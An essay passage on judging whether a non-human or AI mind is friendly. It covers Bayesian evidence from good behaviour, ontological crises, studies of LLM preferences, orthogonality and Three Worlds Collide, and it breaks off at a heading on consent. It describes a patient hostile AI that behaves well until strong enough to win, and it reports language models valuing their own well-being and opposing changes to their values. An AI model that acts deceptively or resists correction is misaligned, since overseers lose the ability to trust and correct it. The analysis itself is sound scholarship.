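A hostile mind might behave well for years because people could respond to bad behaviour by moving away, defending themselves or, if the mind were a machine, switching it off. Bayes' theorem, which gave a way to test Hogarth's inference about his message, also shows how slowly we can distinguish such a mind from a friendly one by its good behaviour.

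Suppose the settlers start at even odds. A friendly mind would act well 99% of the time, since it makes occasional mistakes, and a patient hostile one would act well 98% of the time. Each good act multiplies the odds of friendliness by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. A hundred good acts in a row multiply them by (0.99/0.98)<sup>100</sup>, or about 2.76, which raises the probability of friendliness from 50% to only about 73%. To reach 99%, the settlers would need more than 450 good acts in a row. One bad act would halve the odds and cancel out nearly 70 good ones.

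If a hostile mind were careless and acted well only 90% of the time, each good act would multiply the odds of friendliness by 1.1, and a hundred good acts would bring them to almost 14,000 to one. So a long record of good behaviour is strong evidence against a careless enemy but weak evidence against a patient one.

The calculation makes the settlers' problem easier by treating every act as a separate chance for the hostile mind to slip. A patient mind might instead behave exactly as a friendly one would until it was strong enough to win, and then commit a single hostile act. Until then, both kinds of mind would be equally likely to produce each good act, so even ten thousand good acts would not change the odds that the mind was friendly.

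The settlers can learn more from occasions when the intelligence would have gained by harming them. Suppose a storm leaves the town helpless for a week, and a patient hostile mind would pass up such a chance to harm it only 20% of the time. If the intelligence does nothing, the odds that it is friendly rise almost fivefold, as much as they would after nearly 160 ordinary good acts. But the chance has to look real, because a hostile mind that suspected the settlers of faking their helplessness would keep behaving well.

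### When the picture of the world changes

Even a mind that sincerely values human welfare might stop benefiting people if its understanding of the world changed. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what the world contains and how it behaves. Suppose programmers give an agent the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and its model treats heat as the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics and adopts a new model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal no longer refers to anything in its model of the world.

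De Blanc proposes translating between the agent's old and new models. Let *O*<sub>0</sub> be the old model, *O*<sub>1</sub> the new one, and *U* the agent's utility function, which gives each state in the old model a score. With a map φ from states in *O*<sub>1</sub> to states in *O*<sub>0</sub>, the agent can score a new state by applying *U* to the corresponding old one. To choose the map, de Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting it directly in the new model. The two models should also predict the same observations for the agent.

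He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. His program matched the two ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The agent still goes to the right-hand end, which is surely what anyone would want.

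The example works because the two corridors are so alike. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He considered avoiding the problem by defining the agent's goal in terms of its sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. But the agent's designers care about the room, and an agent with such a goal might tamper with the thermometer.

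"Human welfare" is much harder to translate than "the right-hand end". Suppose the intelligence first models the town as 400 people, each with one body and one life, and wants every one of them to be healthy. Later it models the town as patterns of information. Making a perfect recording of a sick woman might now count as keeping her alive, and so might replacing her overnight with a healthier copy. The intelligence need not have deceived anyone or become less kind in its own view. The settlers' thirty years of observations would all date from before the change.

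People have such crises too. Someone who has promised never to eat fish, and then learns that whales are mammals, has to decide whether the promise still covers whales. People usually manage to adjust, and de Blanc suggests finding out how they do it.

### Turning choices into utilities

The settlers cannot ask the intelligence what it prefers, but researchers can put questions to a language model by the thousand. In the best-known attempt, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 possible outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt described two outcomes and told the model to reply with only "A" or "B". The team repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), choosing the values that best fitted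 the answers under this formula:

P(model chooses *x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, and it converts a gap in utility into a probability. If *x* has an average utility one point higher than *y*, and both variances are one half, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

The answers were surprisingly consistent. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three options. An example of a cycle is preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. The fitted utilities also predicted choices better in larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

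Some of the values that Mazeika and colleagues found in language models were disturbing. They fitted a curve, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, to the utility a model assigned to saving *N* lives in each country, then compared the curves to obtain exchange rates between lives. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and appeared to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, but also more averse to coercive power.

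Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". However, the formula assumes that the planner chooses what the model prefers, apart from random noise. A model that always gave the answer it expected the questioner to like could produce equally orderly utilities. The team also found that a simple statistical tool could predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. Such evidence might have settled Alice's case, but a model could also have an internal record of what questioners like to hear.

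### Whether the preferences hold steady

The forced choice may have created some of the preferences it was meant to measure. When a model chose "A" whichever outcome was listed first, Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as indifference and averaged it out. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, let a model state that it was indifferent, and the high-level findings did not replicate. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer that two options were equal or that it depended. When the models stated their preferences, the share of such answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models.

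Preferences can also be orderly within one list of outcomes but not extend sensibly beyond it. Someone who prefers a week's holiday to a bicycle, for example, should normally prefer a better week's holiday to the same bicycle. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built 100 "value ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, chose each version at least as often as the one below it in only 41.3% of comparisons, or 58.6% when it could reason first. A smaller GPT-5.4 model did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as failure, but the results make it hard to argue that coherence simply grows with a model's size.

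The task a model is doing can also affect the preferences it shows. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make the same choices with no stated task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and for the typical pair of outcomes the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing the school essay. It did so for none of the regions when no task was stated. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to determine whether the models' preferences had changed or only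 their guesses about what users expected.

A model's stable ranking of outcomes might still have little influence on what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that fitted utilities predicted seven models' choices with 94.4% accuracy on pairs left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Judges who did not know the prize preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. However, the models did worse work when the prize was plainly harmful, so some outcomes did affect their behaviour.

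The best evidence for stable preferences comes from experiments in which models had to act on their choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of real tasks and made them start on the one they picked. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. The models avoided long stretches of tedious work, and almost always preferred questions similar to what they wrote about when they could choose their own topic. They also strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, even when that answer might help.

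The models preferred questions from people who sounded distressed. That could be a sign of goodwill, but we would also expect the same preference if training had rewarded the models for comforting people.

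## Whether human morality applies to non-human minds

Suppose the settlers learn what the intelligence wants, and human welfare is not among its goals. One settler isn't worried because she expects it to realise in time that people matter. A second calls the intelligence wicked. A third objects that "wicked" is a word for people and no more applies to the intelligence than to a glacier. The first settler is predicting which values a mind will acquire as it becomes more intelligent. The other two are arguing about whether moral words apply to a mind that does not share human values, and they could still argue about this if everyone agreed that her prediction was wrong.

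### The orthogonality thesis

The hopeful settler's view is common. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that a more intelligent AI will also be more moral. History offers limited support for this. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. But many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had lost their posts, so they did not need unusual moral insight to oppose Hitler. Two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, supported him enthusiastically. All these scientists also started out with human motives.

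Bostrom denies that intelligence brings any particular values with it. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end.
2. That skill can serve any end. A forester's knowledge of how to keep a wood alive would also help someone who wanted to kill it.
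3. Intelligence would therefore rule out a goal only if becoming more intelligent changed what a mind wanted.
4. It might do this by giving the mind new beliefs, such as the belief that killing is wrong, which then gave it new motives. But the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone. The belief that a house is on fire makes people run out of it only because they want to live.

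Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. A strong enough desire might override any motive that came from a belief, or a mind might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. A system might also be too alien to have anything like beliefs and desires but still pursue a goal. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

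The thesis is about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for arguing that highly intelligent minds with bad goals are possible, then relying on the much stronger claim that they are likely. The criticism is fair, since none of the four steps shows how often great intelligence will come with bad goals. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, but it too argues that superintelligent agents with almost arbitrary goals can exist, not that they probably will. The settlers can conclude that being clever does not guarantee that the intelligence is kind. To estimate how kind it is likely to be, they would need to know how it came to have its goals.

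### Why a mind might keep a bad goal

A mind that can rewrite its own goals will usually have a reason not to, because it will judge any new goal by its present one, as Yudkowsky's car-painting AI did. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) imagines a paperclip maximizer that considers changing its goal to preserving ecosystems and decides against it because the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

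The exceptions are odd. Suppose a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer starts to care about ecosystems, and offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximizer agrees and rewrites its goal for the sake of paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximizer could not see that ecosystems were worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a mind that changed its goal for that reason must have wanted whatever was most valuable all along. He later admitted that this answer was somewhat circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal such as making paperclips. People do seem to change their final goals. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. He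 suggests that this person may already want to become someone who cares in that way.

An indifferent mind is dangerous because it would probably want the resources that people live on. Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the tendency of minds with very different final goals to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, surviving and improving their technology. Even a modest goal may not limit how much such a mind takes. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might use any amount of material to check repeatedly that it had made 32. The danger depends on what the mind can do, since a weak mind, or one with equally powerful rivals, may lose more than it gains by taking more resources.

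### Whether reason requires morality

Immanuel Kant thought that moral demands came from reason, and so applied to every rational being, whatever its body or history. Someone who makes a promise intending to break it relies on other people's trust, which would not exist if everyone did the same. An alien who made a false promise would rely on trust in the same way. If Kant was right, a more rational mind should see more clearly what morality requires and be more strongly moved to do it.

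The philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends a modern Kantian view, on which anyone who acts on a consistent policy is already committed to morality. Allan Gibbard replied that someone like the Roman emperor Caligula could consistently try to cause as much suffering as possible. A Kantian would need to find a contradiction in this person's thinking, and it is hard to see where one would be. She could instead call him irrational in a sense that involves more than inconsistency. Bostrom can accept this, because his thesis is only about skill at planning, which such a person might have.

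*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) tries a different way of arguing from consistency to ethics. It starts from the difficulty of specifying even a simple-sounding goal. An AI that wants to maximize paperclips has to know whether staples count, and whether paperclips still count once there is no paper left to clip. No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so the AI must learn its final goal. But if it corrects the goal by some standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal, and if it uses no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen answers that the AI can look for the version of the goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.

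He then argues that a coherent mind has to cooperate with its future self. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined a woman, Hortense, who, like the man in Parfit's example, does not mind pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She will be horrified when the day comes, so she also has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital against her will.

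An AI that can copy itself will find no sharp line between its future self and its descendants. Petersen thinks it will also find no sharp line between itself and its predecessors, including the people who designed it. The designers' purposes, in turn, aren't sharply separate from other people's. An AI that tried to fit all these goals together would be doing something very close to ethics.

Each step has some appeal, but the last ones seem weak. Red shades into orange without being orange, and an AI could know exactly what its designers wanted without wanting it. People often understand their parents' hopes and see themselves as carrying on the family, but still choose a different life. Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He also concedes that his argument might not apply to an AI whose goal was simple enough to write down exactly,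 such as making as many objects as possible from one alloy in one precise shape.

### Whether a clever mind would reconsider its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to step back from a task and consider it in a wider context. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which takes a goal as given. Müller and Cannon give the example of a greatly improved program for playing the board game Go. People who fear such a program expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider this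 distinction arbitrary.

The best reply is that the program could have the thought and not act on it. Dung allows that a superintelligence might answer moral questions better than any human. If it wanted only to win at Go, those answers would give it no reason to play less ruthlessly. Häggström makes the bolder claim that such a program would reject the thought as false, because to it "more important" could only mean "leading to more wins". This claim seems unnecessary, since the program could understand what people mean by "important" without adopting their priorities.

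Both replies would fail if moral truths motivated everyone who understood them. Häggström calls the conditions for this "the Moral Realism Tall Order". Moral realism would have to be true, meaning that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. Any sufficiently intelligent mind would also have to be able to discover these truths, and discovering them would have to motivate it to act on them. Häggström is sceptical that all these conditions hold but does not rule it out. Even if they did, humans would not necessarily be protected, because the true morality might rank something above their survival.

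The last requirement is a version of moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right involves having a motive or reason to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65.35% of specialists in this branch of philosophy accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41.18% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the actual share is probably lower.

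He also argues that internalism offers less protection than it seems to. A professor of ethics might know all the arguments but feel no inclination to act on them. A strict internalist says that this professor does not sincerely judge anything to be wrong, and only uses "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that announced "killing is wrong" and then turned everyone into paperclips would not have made a real moral judgement, but classifying its words this way would not save anyone.

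The way minds learn might still connect values and abilities. Dung discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to notice morally relevant features of a situation and learning to notice other features depend on each other. If Railton is right, it would be hard to produce a brilliant mind with no moral sense. Dung replies that in reinforcement learning, engineers can choose almost any reward, and that game-playing programs have become very good at earning meaningless ones, such as points collected by going round in circles forever. But he leaves open whether the much broader abilities of a superintelligence could also come from almost any reward.

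### What cooperation can explain

Another argument is that intelligent minds will discover morality because it benefits them. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Bedrock of Morality*, one commenter compares morality with counting. Someone counting sheep is approximating truths about numbers, and the commenter thinks humans are approximating equally objective truths about well-being and cooperation, which any group of agents would benefit from finding.

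Game theory supports part of this. Suppose two parties meet repeatedly, with probability δ that each meeting leads to another. Each gets *R* per meeting if they cooperate. A party that betrays the other gets *T* once, and *P* per meeting after that because trust has collapsed. If *T* is greater than both *R* and *P*, cooperating pays when

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, cooperation is worthwhile as long as the two players have at least an even chance of meeting again.

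Now suppose one party becomes so powerful that the other cannot punish it. The powerful party then does at least as well after a betrayal as it did by cooperating, so *P* is at least as large as *R*. The right-hand side is then at least 1, so cooperation is not worthwhile if the future is at all uncertain. This argument gives a superintelligence a reason to cooperate with its equals, but perhaps none to cooperate with humans.

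Evolution seems to have given people feelings such as sympathy and guilt that make them cooperate even when they don't benefit from it. An alien from a social species might have similar feelings. But a mind could also calculate each time whether to keep its word, without ever feeling bad about breaking it.

### Whether moral words apply outside human life

The brother who compared the intelligence to a glacier might argue that moral categories do not apply to it, because they developed among humans, who raise children, share food and hold grudges, and the intelligence is outside that life. On this view, calling it wicked is no more true than calling it innocent.

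His first premise is right about history. Ruse and Wilson, in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, complain that philosophers have treated ethical premises like mathematical ones, as if they did not depend on human evolution, even though the human brain makes every decision about right and wrong. But whether a word applies depends on what it requires, and its origin doesn't settle that. People learned what "poisonous" meant from plants and snakes, yet a gas on an unvisited planet can be poisonous to humans. An octopus that squirts water at a researcher, however, is not being rude, because rudeness requires customs that the octopus does not share.

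The second premise is only partly true. The intelligence has changed the air that people breathe, even though it may have no family, customs or language. Words that describe effects on human life can therefore apply to it, even if words that assume it takes part in that life cannot. The brother's argument works for "rude" and perhaps for "wicked", but not for "harmful".

### Predicting, judging and blaming

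Suppose the intelligence starts to drain the river that supplies the town. The settlers might respond in four ways, each requiring them to know something different about the intelligence.

They could predict when their water will run out without knowing anything about the intelligence's psychology. If the river falls by two centimetres a day and their intake pipe is a metre below the surface, they have 50 days left. Knowing the intelligence's goals would help them guess what it might do if they dug a well, but a simple pattern in its behaviour is enough for some forecasts. Bostrom suggests three ways to predict even a superintelligence too complex to analyse. People might know what its designers wanted it to do or which human brain it was copied from, or they could ask what would be useful for almost any goal.

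They could judge the outcome. Losing the town's water is bad for the people who live there, and it would be just as bad if a landslide had blocked the river. This judgement needs facts about the river and a standard for how well human lives are going. People may dispute the standard, but that dispute is not about the intelligence's mind.

Judging its character requires more. To call it callous, the settlers would need to know that it understands, in some way, that people are suffering, and that this makes little or no difference to what it does. If it has never noticed that people drink, it is only ignorant. To call it kind, they would need evidence of goodwill. Neither judgement requires it to have feelings like ours, know human customs or use moral words. "Hostile" can therefore be literally true of an alien mind that wants people to fare badly, even if it has no idea of right and wrong.

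Blame requires the most of a mind. Müller and Cannon set out two standard conditions for holding someone responsible for an action. The person must have been in a position to know what they were doing, and must have been able to respond to reasons for and against it, including moral reasons. A paperclip maximizer could easily meet the first condition, because it would know exactly what it was doing to people. It would fail the second if only reasons to do with paperclips could change its mind. Philosophers have a similar disagreement about blaming psychopaths, some of whom may fully understand moral rules but not be moved by them.

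P. F. Strawson argued in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) that to resent someone is to see them as a participant in human relationships, who owes us some regard and can be expected to show it. When we stop seeing them this way, we start to think about how to manage or treat them. The settlers might have to think about the intelligence this way from the start. They could build a dam, bargain with the intelligence or leave without deciding whether it deserved their anger.

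The neighbour who calls the intelligence wicked seems to be both judging its character and blaming it. He might be right that it is hostile even if he is wrong to blame it. His brother might be right about blame, but he would be wrong to conclude that "hostile" is therefore only a figure of speech.

### Ruse and Street on morality and evolution

A judgment of character can include approval or disapproval, and people may wonder whether a human's disapproval could be correct for everyone. The philosopher Michael Ruse raised this question in a 1985 essay, "Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?" He has long argued that morality is a product of evolution. In *Evolutionary Theory and Christian Ethics*, he concludes that Darwinism "points to an essential relativism about morality". In Sommers, *An Interview with Michael Ruse*, he calls morality "an invention of the genes rather than of humans".

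On this view, if a species on Andromeda had evolved without any feeling that rape was wrong, its members would not have missed any moral truth. Humans would still condemn rape, but by human standards. Much of a verdict of "friendly" would not depend on who is judging, because whether the Andromedans help people and care about them are facts about the Andromedans. Only the further claim that goodwill is better than indifference would be true by the standards of creatures like us.

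Evolution does not show that the Andromedans' conduct is acceptable, either. Following Hume, Ruse holds that we cannot derive moral obligations directly from facts about evolution. He points out that venereal disease thrives while the great apes are close to extinction, but this does not make gonorrhoea better than a chimpanzee. Evolution might explain why the Andromedans feel no guilt, but their victims could still suffer.

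Moral realists, who hold that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, can object that the origin of a belief does not make it false. Evolution also gave people the ability to count, and two and two still make four. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), Street argues that this objection is not enough. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, most obviously the survival of their children, so realists have to say whether it pushed human values towards the moral truths.

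If natural selection did not push our values toward objective moral truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to have ended up close to those truths. If it did, moral realists need to explain why, and a simpler explanation is that our values helped our ancestors reproduce. Miscounting lions was dangerous because the lions were really there, but ancestors who cared about their children left more descendants whether or not such care was objectively good.

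Street herself is a constructivist. She holds that what someone has reason to do depends on the values they already hold, once those values are consistent and they have the facts right. On this view, a mind could think everything through, make no mistake, and still care nothing for people. Humans would have good reason to defend themselves against such a mind, and the settlers could truthfully call it indifferent or hostile, but not mistaken about what is really valuable.

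Street also used social insects to illustrate how different evolved values might be. Charles Darwin had suggested in 1871 that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. IEET's *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?* describes a reply by the realist Erik Wielenberg, who thinks social insects are so unlike us that it is hard to tell whether the laws of nature would allow a species to live like them and also have a moral sense. In his view, the long human childhood, with its need for lasting couples and extra carers, did much to create our ability to see moral truths.

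If Wielenberg is right, aliens who can recognise moral truths may have had to evolve somewhat as we did, and might share more of our values than Street expects. But this would offer little reassurance about an AI, which has no childhood. Other realists try to explain the match between evolution and morality by supposing that survival is usually good. Selection would then have pushed people towards something good, though not because it was good. Street can ask how these realists know that survival is good, since evolution would have given them that belief whether or not it was true.

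### Moral Twin Earth

Suppose an alien mind has its own word for what one should do. It might disagree with humans about morality, or it might be talking about something else. In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed a test case based on Hilary Putnam's story about a planet called Twin Earth. A clear liquid fills the planet's lakes and quenches thirst, but has a different chemical composition from water. When the inhabitants call this liquid "water", they do not contradict us, because they are talking about a different substance.

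On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" much as we do, to decide what to do and to praise or criticise each other. Suppose our use of the word tracks whatever has the best consequences overall, while theirs tracks a set of strict rules, perhaps because they feel guilt more readily and sympathy less. One of us says it is right to break a promise if doing so saves two strangers, and a twin says it is not. If "right", like "water", referred to whatever each group's use of the word tracks, both could be correct and they would not be disagreeing. Horgan and Timmons think the two obviously disagree.

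This supports applying moral words to some very alien minds. Suppose an intelligence confined the settlers to a valley and said it was treating them well. If "well" guided its choices as it guides ours, the settlers could tell it that it was wrong. That argument would be harder to have with a mind that had no word with such a role. People and a paperclip maximizer, for example, would be in conflict over the world's steel, but they need not disagree about anything. Moral Twin Earth shows that the settlers might have a real argument with the intelligence about what friendliness requires, but not whether the intelligence is friendly.

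Horgan and Timmons aimed the example at realists who think moral words get their meaning from whatever properties cause people to use them. David Copp replied that "right" might be the best translation of the twins' word even if the two words did not mean exactly the same thing. A realist could also say that a word's role in guiding action determines what it refers to. People on both planets would then be talking about the same property, and at least one group would be wrong about it.

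### The pebble sorters

Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) describes a species whose great passion is making heaps of pebbles of the correct size. The correct sizes are prime numbers. The species all agree that 7 and 13 are correct and 8 is not, but they can't say why. An early leader made a heap of 91 (7 × 13) from precious stones, and centuries later his people scattered it as a mistake. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957 (19 × 103) until a philosopher set a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

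The pebble sorters are about to build AIs. A few relativists warn that an AI might prefer heaps of 8 pebbles. Most pebble sorters find this absurd, because their civilisations have made better heaps as they became more educated, while their closest animal relatives make heaps of only 2 or 3. They are confident that a superintelligence will make the best heaps of all.

The pebble sorters make the same mistake as the hopeful settler. As a reader pointed out in the comments, a superintelligence would quickly work out that correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles. It might then explain this to the pebble sorters and continue pursuing its own goals. Yudkowsky holds that "right" refers to what humans care about on reflection, such as the lives of sentient beings, and that pebble sorters aren't trying to do what is right. He does not conclude that all standards are equally good. Pebble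 sorters and humans could agree on every fact about primes and suffering and still care about different things.

Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth example suggests instead that the pebble sorters and humans may really disagree about what to do, because "correct" guides the pebble sorters' lives as "right" guides ours. But the pebble sorters' word applies to heaps rather than to promises, harm and blame, as the twins' word does. It's not clear how much of the role of "right" a word must share for the two sides to be disagreeing rather than talking about different things.

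The pebble sorters would call an AI friendly if it filled the galaxy with prime heaps. Humans would call the same AI indifferent to humans and probably lethal, and both descriptions could be accurate. Anyone judging whether an AI is friendly has to specify whose good they mean, just as anyone calling a substance poisonous has to specify to whom.

A moral realist can reply that the story makes morality look arbitrary by comparing it with something that obviously is. The fact that 13 is prime gives nobody a reason to make heaps of 13 pebbles, but the realist thinks another creature's agony gives everyone a reason to help. If that is right, a superintelligence that ignored human suffering would be missing or disregarding a reason, unlike one that ignored the heaps. The story illustrates the orthogonality thesis but does not prove it, because it assumes that moral facts would influence such a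 mind no more than facts about primes would. The realist still has to show that a mind that recognised the reason would act on it.

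## Minds that mean well by values humans reject

Suppose the settlers learn that the intelligence does care about them and would help them even if it gained nothing. It has concluded that they would be much better off if they could never feel pain again, so it plans to alter their brains in the spring. The settlers understand the plan and have told the intelligence they don't want it.

The intelligence has goodwill but doesn't share the settlers' values. Let *B* be how well a human life goes by the intelligence's standard, and *H* how well it goes by the person's own. Goodwill requires only that *w*, the weight the intelligence gives to human well-being, is positive. Suppose making a life painless raises *B* from 40 to 90 and lowers *H* from 60 to 30. If *w* were zero, the intelligence would have no reason to make the change, and the larger *w* is, the more trouble it would take to make it.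 So when a change raises *B* but lowers *H*, more goodwill can leave people worse off by their own standard.

### The Babyeaters and the Superhappies

Yudkowsky explored a case like this in *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a novella written partly to illustrate his views on the nature of morality. In it, a human spaceship investigating an exploded star meets ships from two unknown species.

The first species look like crystal insects. *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the opening chapter, explains how their morality developed. Their ancestors spawned hundreds of young at a time and began farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees. Each tribe kept its young in a common pen but could not feed them all. Any parent gained by adding more, but the tribe did better if the adults ate most of the young and raised the rest well. Tribes therefore punished parents who spared their own. The feelings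 that enforced this rule later became the basis of honour and friendship too. Their word for "good" literally means eating children, and they use the same symbol for "wrong" and "mercy".

The Babyeaters, as the humans call them, eat their children, who can talk and who scream while being eaten. The parents love their children and regard overcoming that love as a holy sacrifice. They could have used technology to have fewer young but chose not to. They are otherwise rather peaceful. They leave their ship undefended and send the humans a huge library, apparently assuming that anyone who holds fire must also eat babies.

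The second species, whom the humans call Superhappies, have abolished pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict among themselves, and devote themselves to pleasure. They share thoughts when they have sex, and they do not lie, joke or tell stories. In the third chapter, *The Super Happy People*, most of their crew collapse on learning what happens to the Babyeater children, because they feel the suffering of others as their own. They find human suffering painful too, and their first message includes "we love you and we want you to be super happy".

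The Superhappies' spokeswoman, the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu, says that if they met a species they could not alter, they would remove their own sympathetic pain and replace it with an urge to relieve the pain of others. This is fairly good evidence of goodwill, at least in a story where the speaker does not lie, because a mind that only wanted its own comfort would remove the pain without adding the urge.

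### The offer and the two endings

In *Three Worlds Decide*, the fifth chapter, the Superhappies propose that all three species change until each finds the others acceptable, with compensation for every change.

| Species | What it must change | What it gets in return |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eat their young only before they become self-aware; give up pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Two neighbouring species that also eat their young |
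| Humans | Give up pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles; have extra infants and eat most of them before they become self-aware | Neighbours who make art that humans like and have a sense of humour; an addition to human love |
| Superhappies | Eat infants on the same terms; learn to enjoy more complex pleasures | Neighbours who no longer suffer |

Akon, who commands the human ship, notices that the Superhappies have offered humanity more than his own crew were going to offer the Babyeaters. He thinks the Superhappies would have proposed the same terms if they had been the weaker side. But they are much stronger, and they intend to impose the changes on the Babyeaters by force. Akon says he is inclined to accept. The Superhappies then destroy the Babyeater ship, which had attacked nobody, to make it easier to reach the children.

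Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the one that *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending* summarises, humanity accepts the bargain. In the other, the ship's Confessor, an officer who may stun anyone who has lost their sanity, stuns Akon, knowing he is sane. The crew fly back to Huygens, the colony that connects this region to the rest of human space, and blow up its star, killing fifteen billion people. The Superhappies can no longer reach the rest of humanity, but they can still rescue the Babyeater children.

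The second ending is awkward for anyone who thinks the crew are defending people's right to decide what they will become. Nobody asks the people of Huygens, and the Confessor overrules a sane commander who had agreed to the deal. Like the Superhappies, the crew act for what they take to be the good of others without their consent. They can reply that preventing an imposed change leaves later generations free to choose it for themselves. That does distinguish them from the Superhappies, but the people who died will never have that choice.

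The Superhappies clearly have goodwill towards humans, though mutual friendship looks unlikely while one side is looking for a star to destroy. They would also reliably produce what they consider a good life, but whether that is a benefit depends on whether *B* or *H* is the right measure. Their values overlap with ours, since both species prefer pleasure to pain, truth to lies and peace to violence, but they value choice much less.

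The Babyeaters are harder to classify as friendly or unfriendly. They behaved well towards the humans, but perhaps only because they had misunderstood humans. In some Babyeater science fiction, decent people must exterminate monsters who do not eat their own children. The Babyeaters seem to have goodwill towards their own young, even though they eat them.

### The puzzle of kindly meant harm

The case of the Superhappies gives rise to an argument with a contradictory conclusion:

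1. The Superhappies care about humans for humans' own sake.
2. They would remake humans to give them what they take to be a good life.
3. Humans understand this and refuse.
4. A mind that cares about us for our own sake is friendly.
5. A mind that would remake us against our informed refusal is not friendly.

The first three statements describe the case, and all five together imply that the Superhappies are both friendly and not friendly. We can resolve the contradiction because "friendly" means goodwill in the fourth statement, while the fifth adds a condition about how a mind should treat people who disagree with it. Someone facing the Superhappies would still want to know what that condition is. Human paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good, suggests some candidates.

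#### Consent

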